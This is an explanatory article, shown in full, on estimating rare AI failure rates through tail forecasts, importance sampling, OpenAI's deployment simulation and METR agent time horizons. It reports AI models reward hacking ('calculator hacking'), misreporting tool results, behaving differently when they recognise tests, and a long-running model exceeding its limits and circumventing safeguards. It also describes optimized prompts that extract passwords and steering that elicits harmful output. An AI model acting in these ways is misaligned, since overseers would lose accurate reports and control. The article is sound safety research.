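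In the invented example, if all the scores follow the pattern in the table, their mean is −2.67 and their standard deviation is 0.125. A bell curve with these values puts p at about 0.0003 for the worst query in a million, but the correct value is 0.054, about 160 times higher. The error arises because the mean and standard deviation mostly describe ordinary queries and are compatible with many different tails. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, since both values are already exact.

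More testing of the same kind does little to improve the mean-and-spread method, because it only makes the estimates of the mean and spread more precise. When Jones and colleagues increased the test from 100 queries to 1,000, the average error of the tail fit fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3, while the error of the mean-and-spread method fell by only 0.08.

The two methods differed far more on behaviour frequency. The tail fit was wrong by a factor of about 6 on average, and the simpler method by a factor of about 4,500. A bell curve falls so steeply that a moderate error in the highest score becomes a huge error in how often such scores occur. In the invented example, the bell curve implies that a p of 0.001 or more occurs about once in 600 million queries, but it occurs once in 1,000. A tester could have noticed the mismatch by plotting the scores, since the test contained such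 a query.

The simpler method and the tail fit had similar errors when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten multiple-choice questions into one measure, perhaps because combining many answers brings the distribution closer to a bell curve. But even then, the simpler method gave estimates that were too low about 80% of the time, compared with about 22% for the tail fit.

### Why the forecasts run high, and when they run low

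An unbiased forecast should be too low about half the time, so 34% means that the tail fit is usually cautious, forecasting too high. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this bias comes from the method itself, since the forecast is too high on average even if the tail is perfectly straight.

This happens because the ten highest scores in a batch depend partly on luck, while their ranks are fixed. Fitting rank as a function of a noisy score tends to make the line too shallow, and a shallower line reaches the one-in-a-million level at a higher score. By Schwarzer and Niekum's figures, the average forecast score in the invented example would correspond to a p of about 0.13 at a million queries instead of 0.054. The bias grows as the forecast extends further. Jones and colleagues noticed this too, in an experiment that used forecasts to decide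 how to allocate a budget for automated attacks on a model.

If the tail bends away from the line, the bend can add to this bias or offset it. When high scores become rare faster than the line predicts, the forecast will be even higher than it should be. When they become rare more slowly, the two errors partly cancel, or the forecast is too low.

The dangerous case is a rare kind of failure that the test set happens to miss. Anthropic compares its method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. But in summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer with a sharp drop in temperature beneath it, which can't be predicted from readings taken within the warm layer. Suppose that 1 query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works on the model. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none of these,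 while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. If the test contained none, its ten highest scores would all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast would be far too low even if those scores lay on a straight line. Dutch hydrologists would have the same problem if a violent kind of storm were missing from their records.

Schwarzer and Niekum built an example of this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. They gave the model a password and told it never to reveal it. Most of the prompts used ordinary tricks, but about 0.3% ended in strings that a computer search had optimized to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimized ones, while a deployment set of 891 contained about three. In one illustrative case from a simpler version of the game, the line predicted a p of about 0.35 for the worst prompt, but the actual value was 0.93.

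The mixture of prompts was artificial, so Schwarzer and Niekum also used a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored these on four measures, including the length of the reply, its toxicity according to a classifier, and the probability that Qwen3-0.6B would begin its reply with an offensive word. They then used samples of 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. The forecasts were too high on average for all four measures, likely because three of them have a ceiling and the straight-line forecast continues past it. On a fifth measure, the total improbability of the reply's wording, the forecasts were too low on average and varied widely. These are scores rather than observed failures, but they are good evidence that one method won't suit every kind of risk. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the economic cost of failures may have a heavier tail than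 anything they measured.

### Training a model to fail predictably

One response is to change the model so that the forecasting method predicts its failures more accurately. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, compared them with the actual scores, and adjusted the model to reduce the difference. At first this often made models more predictable by making them worse, because the forecasts tend to be too high and raising the real risk could also reduce the difference. They therefore blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a prompt, and penalised changes to the model's other behaviour.

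On the small model, the new training reduced the squared error of the worst-prompt forecast about 60-fold for passwords not used in training, compared with less than 20-fold for ordinary training against leaks. Both kinds of training made leaks extremely unlikely, even on the worst prompts, but the new training changed the model's responses to ordinary conversation far less.

The advantage was less clear elsewhere. In a simulated task where an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, the new training and ordinary training improved the forecasts about equally (14-fold and 15-fold), although the new training did better after a simple correction to both sets of forecasts. On a language model 13 times larger, the improvement was only 1.4-fold over three runs, partly because the larger model's failures were already easier to forecast.

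A more basic limit is that the training pool contained optimized prompts of the same kind as those in the final test, with only the passwords changed. A developer can include a known attack in training, but the experiments are not evidence that the method would help with a kind of failure nobody has found yet.

### Making rare outputs common

All of these forecasts require a value of p for each test query, and estimating it by sampling takes many answers. A test of 1,000 queries with 100 answers each requires 100,000 answers, and 100 answers per query are still too few to measure a p of 1 in 10,000.

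Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. They first took one answer to each request, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

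| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and the last column is very sensitive to its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would mark 63% of requests as having drawn a harmful answer even if none had. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged answers less often than this, at least for Olmo.

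To measure small probabilities more cheaply, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, and then reweight each answer to correct for the alteration:

p = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x), over answers x from the altered model

Here h(x) is 1 if the answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and Q(x) is the probability that the altered model does.

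Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 prompts, the altered model does so for one in five, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely to come from the altered model. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful. Counting each as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer gives 0.05 per 500, so the original model's estimated rate is 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of the estimate. Sampling 500 answers from the original model instead would turn up no harmful ones 95% of the time, and reaching the same 9% standard error would take more than a million answers.

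Real gains are smaller, because the weight P(x)/Q(x) varies between answers and a few large weights can dominate the average. The altered model must therefore fail often but otherwise stay close to the original. Angell and colleagues create it by *activation steering*. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it. They can also blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or let the original model take over after the first few tokens.

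The researchers used the *cross-entropy method* to choose how much to steer, how much to blend and when to switch. They generated answers under many random settings and weighted the harmful ones to reflect how likely the original model is to produce them. They then picked the setting that makes these weighted answers most probable, so that the altered model fails in roughly the ways the original does. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the setting and then applied it to all of them.

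The method's estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked on ordinary questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and it helped most where such answers were rarest. But some estimates were below 1 in a billion, and brute-force sampling with 10,000 answers can't check estimates much below 1 in 10,000.

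Importance sampling can also miss failures. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the altered model has to cover every way in which the original fails, and building such a model usually requires the knowledge that testers hope to gain. Suppose the original model fails equally often in two ways, but the alteration makes only one of them more common. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model will almost certainly contain only that one, and the estimate will be about half the true value. Like the sample variance, the estimate is right on average but usually wrong in a single sample.

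### Other wordings and new queries

An accurate p for one query may be a poor guide to p for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without changing their meaning, and found that p could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%, a risk that a developer would have missed by testing only the original wording.

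They then tried to predict the worst p among queries they had not used. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a p of at most τ, then:

probability that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions matched the results well, but this was an easy test. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to testing and 70% to a group representing deployment. Nearly every original request therefore had rewordings in both groups, and the deployment group was only a little more than twice the size of the test group. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further. Importance sampling could improve the values of p used in such forecasts, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. Angell and colleagues haven't yet tried it on long conversations or on models that reason before they answer.

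### Estimates from a model's internals

Any sampling method can find a failure only by producing it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has looked for methods without this limit. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) consider a model that always chooses its most likely next token. They try to estimate how often a random input from a specified distribution would make the model choose a particular token, even when no input in the sample does. They call this *low probability estimation*.

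One of their approaches uses the model's *logits*, the scores it computes for every candidate token before choosing the one with the highest score. Suppose that on ordinary inputs an unwanted token's logit averages 10 points below the highest of the others, and that this gap has a standard deviation of 2. The model chooses the unwanted token only if the gap shrinks to zero, which is 5 standard deviations below its average. If the gap follows a bell curve, this will happen for about 3 inputs in 10 million, and the tester can calculate that rate without finding any such input.

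Wu and Hilton compared methods that extrapolate from a model's internals with importance sampling, using small language models. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. The extrapolation depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, as do the forecasts based on the mean and standard deviation of the scores. If a rare input makes the model compute its answer in a different way, the size of the gap on ordinary inputs may not help predict that answer.

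## OpenAI's forecasts of ChatGPT misbehaviour before release

OpenAI has checked its forecasts against real users' queries, which Jones and colleagues did not do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave, then measured how often they did. For the newest model in the study, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the measured rate. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and a larger test would not have corrected it.

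### Replaying old conversations

The method, called *deployment simulation*, starts with recent conversations between users and the current model. Researchers remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then writes the next answer. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the answers for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad answers is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real answers. An automated audit also searches the simulated answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.

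Each simulation covers only one answer. Any earlier answers in the conversation came from the old model, and the user never responds to the new model's answer. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. The 20 categories of misbehaviour included forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and misconduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to some uses of these models.

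The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team later found two errors in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with. Correcting these errors made the method look worse, and the team reported the corrected results.

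### How good the forecasts were

The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
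| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were good. For example, the simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But the forecast was too low in all five categories where it was wrong by a factor of two or more.

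Over all three releases, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2.

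Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual safety tests, a set of challenging prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. This test covers only forbidden content. Over the three releases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

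Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were for extremist content. None of the four models failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, but the real rate rose, fell and rose again. GPT-5.4 also failed 0.0% of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, but in real use it gave 11.4 bad answers per 100,000 in that category.

Overall, the simulation did not predict the real rates better than an assumption of no change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, and its average score on the registered measure of accuracy was slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance. OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories in which the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, where the simulation was closer in eight. This comparison favours the simulation, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on rates selected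 for having changed. Also, nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

The simulation does give a developer a forecast before release. In eight categories, it predicted that the rate of misbehaviour would change by a factor of at least 1.5. It got the direction right in five, and in four it was closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change. In the other three, it predicted a fall but the rate rose. Eight categories from one release are too few for a firm verdict, but these results show that a forecast of a large improvement wasn't enough reason to be less cautious.

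### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. This is a form of *reward hacking*, where a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues say their audit would have found it before that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

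For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the team later measured 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so from that prediction OpenAI would have expected the behaviour to become much rarer, but it roughly tripled.

Sampling error can't explain the gap between the simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and the later measurement of 35.2. The simulation produced about 200,000 answers, so its rate amounts to three or four cases. If the true rate in the simulation had been 35.2, the expected number would have been about 70, and the probability of seeing four or fewer would be far below one in a trillion. The later measurement was also precise, with a standard error of about 6%, because it was based on roughly 250 cases in a sample of 700,000.

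To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. This gave them three rates to compare:

- A is the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering messages in GPT-5.2's conversations.
- B is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages in its own conversations, still in simulation.
- C is the rate in GPT-5.4's real answers.

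The total error is then the product of two ratios:

C/A = (C/B) × (B/A)

C/B measures how unfaithful the simulation is, because B and C differ only in the technical environment. B/A measures distribution shift, because A and B differ only in the conversations. The two errors can offset each other. If A is 20, B is 10 and C is 20, the forecast is exactly right even though each ratio is off by a factor of two.

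Most of the largest errors came from unfaithful simulation. If the simulation had been perfectly faithful, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The shift in conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most about 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the simulation must explain the remaining factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated answers with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Such a mismatch seems especially likely to affect a behaviour that depends on a browser tool.

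More simulated answers would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. But developers can look for this kind of error before a release by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real behaviour. They then have to assume that the new model's error will be similar.

Simulation is harder for agents, because their tools read and change files, databases and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to online services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model, asked to pick the real session from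 a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these resources and 11.6% when it did not. A rate near 50% means that the judge could not tell the two apart. But the team had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool this judge, so another judge might be better at spotting simulated sessions.

### Conversations change from week to week

Misbehaviour rates in the middle categories varied more within a single model's lifetime than from one model to the next. The change between models was larger in the categories that varied most. The comparison covered the three earlier models, because the data for GPT-5.4 spanned too short a period.

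Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions and other adjustments during each deployment. Chance probably contributed as well, since a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only about five times in a week's sample of 50,000 answers. Still, the results show that the same model can have different failure rates in November and December, and a forecast based on November's conversations will reflect that month's mix of users and requests. Williams and colleagues used past conversations from a long period and now think that the most recent ones might have been better. When OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5, it described the estimates as imperfect, partly because user traffic drifts over time.

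Much older conversations were still useful. The team repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 while using much earlier models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Simulations using WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, somewhat better than chance. In a companion post, OpenAI suggests that people who agree to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, so some problems may never appear in public collections. This limits outside researchers, who can't see private conversations.

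### Models that recognize tests

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. Its test results can then be steady but unrepresentative of its behaviour in deployment.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 conversations it classifies as real and in none it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of test conversations, it will misbehave in only 1 test in 100,000. A batch of 10,000 tests would then have about a 90% chance of showing no failures, and that result would give a zero-failure bound of 0.03%. If the model misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate in deployment will be 0.095%, about three times the bound. A million tests would produce about ten failures, and the rate estimated from them would be about 95 times too low.

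To see how easily a model can recognize tests, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. The transcripts came from ordinary tests of coding, mathematics and honesty, from simulated deployment, and from real conversations.

| Source of transcript | Classified as a test | Reasoning about being graded or watched |
|---|---|---|
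| Ordinary tests | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |

The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do.

A model can recognize a test when asked without thinking about it while answering. GPT-5.2 classified all the transcripts from SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, as tests, but the model working on those tasks never wrote in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested. In a group of tests for scheming, it wrote this in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Nearly all the runs in which it did so came from a single test that gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Models may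 recognize a test without writing it down, so these percentages are probably minimums.

OpenAI says that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Deployment simulation should reduce the problem, since the model sees messages that real people wrote. GPT-5.2's mentions of being tested were slightly rarer in simulation than in real use. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because the simulation had fewer tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspicious.

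The advantage may be shrinking. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so some of the gap between those sessions and Astra's runs may exist because Astra shows evaluation awareness more often in general. A judge comparing simulated sessions with real ones chose Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time, which suggests that the simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect.

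Astra seriously overstepped its instructions in 34 of the simulated runs, compared with 73 for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer such cases than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better, but it relies on a model's written reasoning to reveal both its misbehaviour and its suspicion that it is being tested. In the same report, OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information and that Astra is better at controlling what it writes there.

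Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. The model mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

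### One failure in ten million

Even a perfectly faithful simulation can find only failures that occur in its sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a deployment of 1 billion would produce about 100 such failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at a failure rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages.

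An audit needs more than one example to detect a new kind of misbehaviour among hundreds of thousands of ordinary answers. Williams and colleagues assumed that theirs would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. They checked 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after the model's release and found no new kinds of misaligned behaviour. By their calculation, this ruled out any with a rate above about 1 in 35,000. That limit is almost seven times higher than the zero-failure bound for a sample of that size, 1 in 233,000, because it allows for an imperfect audit. A behaviour just under their limit could still occur nearly 2,900 times in 100 million conversations.

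The researchers suggest using the idea behind importance sampling to choose conversations, which could allow known dangers to be measured with less computation. This would not help with failures that require an ability or tool the old model lacked, because users of that model would have had little reason to ask for anything that relied on it. It also would not reveal failures that build up over many steps, as long as each simulation stops after a single answer.

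## AI agents that run for hours, days or months

An agent that works for days may take thousands of steps, carrying forward the notes it wrote, the files it changed and the messages it sent. Errors can carry forward too, as one small error did in the Patriot's clock, but an agent's errors can be of almost any kind, including a false record of what it has already done.

### OpenAI's long-running model

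OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and sometimes exceeded limits that OpenAI had set. The company paused access to the model.

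Longer runs give an agent more chances to fail. If the chance of failure is the same in every hour, testers can allow for this by counting hours instead of runs. But OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Short tests could miss this problem, just as short runs of the Patriot missile system didn't reveal its clock error.

OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better and reports that the model then stayed aligned through longer runs. It also built new tests from the failures it had seen, aiming to match the content and length of real runs. A new monitor reviews the steps of a run together and can pause the run, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

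When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were of low severity. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many runs or hours those weeks included, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. The replay also tested the safeguards only against kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about.

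### A half-life for AI agents

Short runs would predict long ones well if an agent's hazard rate stayed constant. Ord (2025) proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* as an explanation for results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. It summarises each model by its *time horizon*, the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate falls to a given level, usually 50%.

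With a constant hazard rate of λ per minute of human time, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

This falls to 80% when t = −ln 0.8/λ and to 50% when t = −ln 0.5/λ. Dividing the first length by the second removes λ:

80% length / 50% length = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

An agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many steps, where failing any one ends the attempt, and that agents may be poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

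The constant-hazard model fitted the early results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the model predicts that they would be only about three times shorter.

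### Claude Opus 4.5

The constant-hazard model was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR estimated its 50% horizon on the original tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's estimate of the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, less than a third of the prediction.

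Noise may explain some of this. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon. Even the bottom of that range predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than the 27 minutes, though that figure is also uncertain.

The way METR calculates the two horizons matters too. Neither is a direct count of successes on tasks of that length. METR fits one curve to the results from all the tasks and reads both horizons off it:

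S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The two figures for Opus 4.5 correspond to a β of about 0.58. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it also implies that the model would complete 20% of tasks that take a person about 52 hours. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to check this prediction. METR warns that better results on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and so *lower* the 80% horizon. The model's successes on much longer tasks may therefore explain part of its apparent unreliability on half-hour ones.

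In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the hazard being constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a *Weibull* curve, e^(−(t/s)^k). The parameter s sets the scale, and k is 1 for a constant hazard, less than 1 for a falling one and more than 1 for a rising one. Hamilton estimated k to be around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

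For a Weibull curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322^(1/k). A k of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. This is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too high. Ord had expected the model to have a lower k, like a person's, and was puzzled that it didn't.

The choice of curve matters much more at high reliability than at low reliability. Ord reports that METR's curve and a Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, a number that agrees with the zero-failure bound.

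### Newer results

METR (2026) has since enlarged its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. But models have improved faster than the tests. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If its hazard were constant, its 80% horizon would be at least 5.2 hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts METR's 80% figure at 4 hours, so the prediction was too high again, though by less than for Opus 4.5 if the true 50% horizon is close to 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't provide a better test of the prediction, because its estimated horizon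 ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated.

Data from real work provide another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Human time for task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first, so under a constant hazard their success rates should be roughly the squares of the rates above them, or 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were much higher. For shorter tasks, a constant hazard is too optimistic. If we treat the first row as three-hour tasks, the October rate predicts 80% success on tasks of about 52 minutes, but Naam estimates that agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting OpenAI's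 data in the agents' favour.

The pattern in METR's results also appears in real work. Agents fail on short tasks more often than their results on long tasks would suggest if the hazard were constant, and their success rate then falls more slowly than a constant hazard would imply as tasks get longer.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that the same pattern appears when every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others. We therefore can't conclude from the pattern that an agent becomes safer the longer it works.

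Suppose an agent has a constant hazard during each task, with a half-life of 20 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks, and half the tasks of every length are easy. Its overall success rate is 80% for tasks of 41 minutes and 50% for tasks of 3 hours 14 minutes. The ratio of those two lengths is about 0.21, whereas it would be 0.322 if all tasks had the same constant hazard, so anyone who fitted a single curve would find a falling hazard. The hazard appears to fall because the agent fails most of the long hard tasks, and the long tasks it completes are mostly easy ones.

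Real tasks vary this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

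### Two short runs or one long run

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the shape of METR's curve can't show whether the hazard falls during a task. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeating each task provides more information. With a constant hazard of λ per hour, the chance that two separate one-hour runs of a task both succeed is e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) = e^(−2λ), which is also the chance of completing one two-hour task of the same difficulty. The two probabilities are equal at each level of difficulty, so they are also equal for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the example above, both are 59%.

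If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run. The chance that both short runs succeed equals the chance that a single run of less than two hours succeeds. For a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, that single run is 2^(1/k) times as long as each short run.

Zhao applied this to METR's published results. On the original tasks, the typical estimate for the leading models implies that two one-hour runs were as likely to both succeed as a single task of about 79 minutes. On the larger set, the equivalent task was about 86 minutes. Both are well short of the two hours that a constant hazard would give, which suggests a rising hazard, the opposite of what Ord and Hamilton concluded.

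The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. Runs that METR launched together might share a technical fault, which would make their results agree and look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches. The rise was still statistically significant for all five leading models on the original tasks, but for only three of the five that Zhao could check on the larger set. None of the ten leading models on the larger set showed a statistically significant rise when Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks for which METR had timed people. Zhao's method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

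Even a sound result would have two possible explanations. Errors may compound as an agent works, or tasks may become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. If an agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, two runs of a task will both succeed exactly as often as a single run does. The method will then indicate a hazard that rises extremely steeply, even if the agent's failures have nothing to do with how long it has been working. Because agents often pass every run of a task or fail every run, the second explanation seems at least as plausible as the first. Zhao says that telling these explanations apart requires repeated runs of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data do not include.

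### Human time and running time

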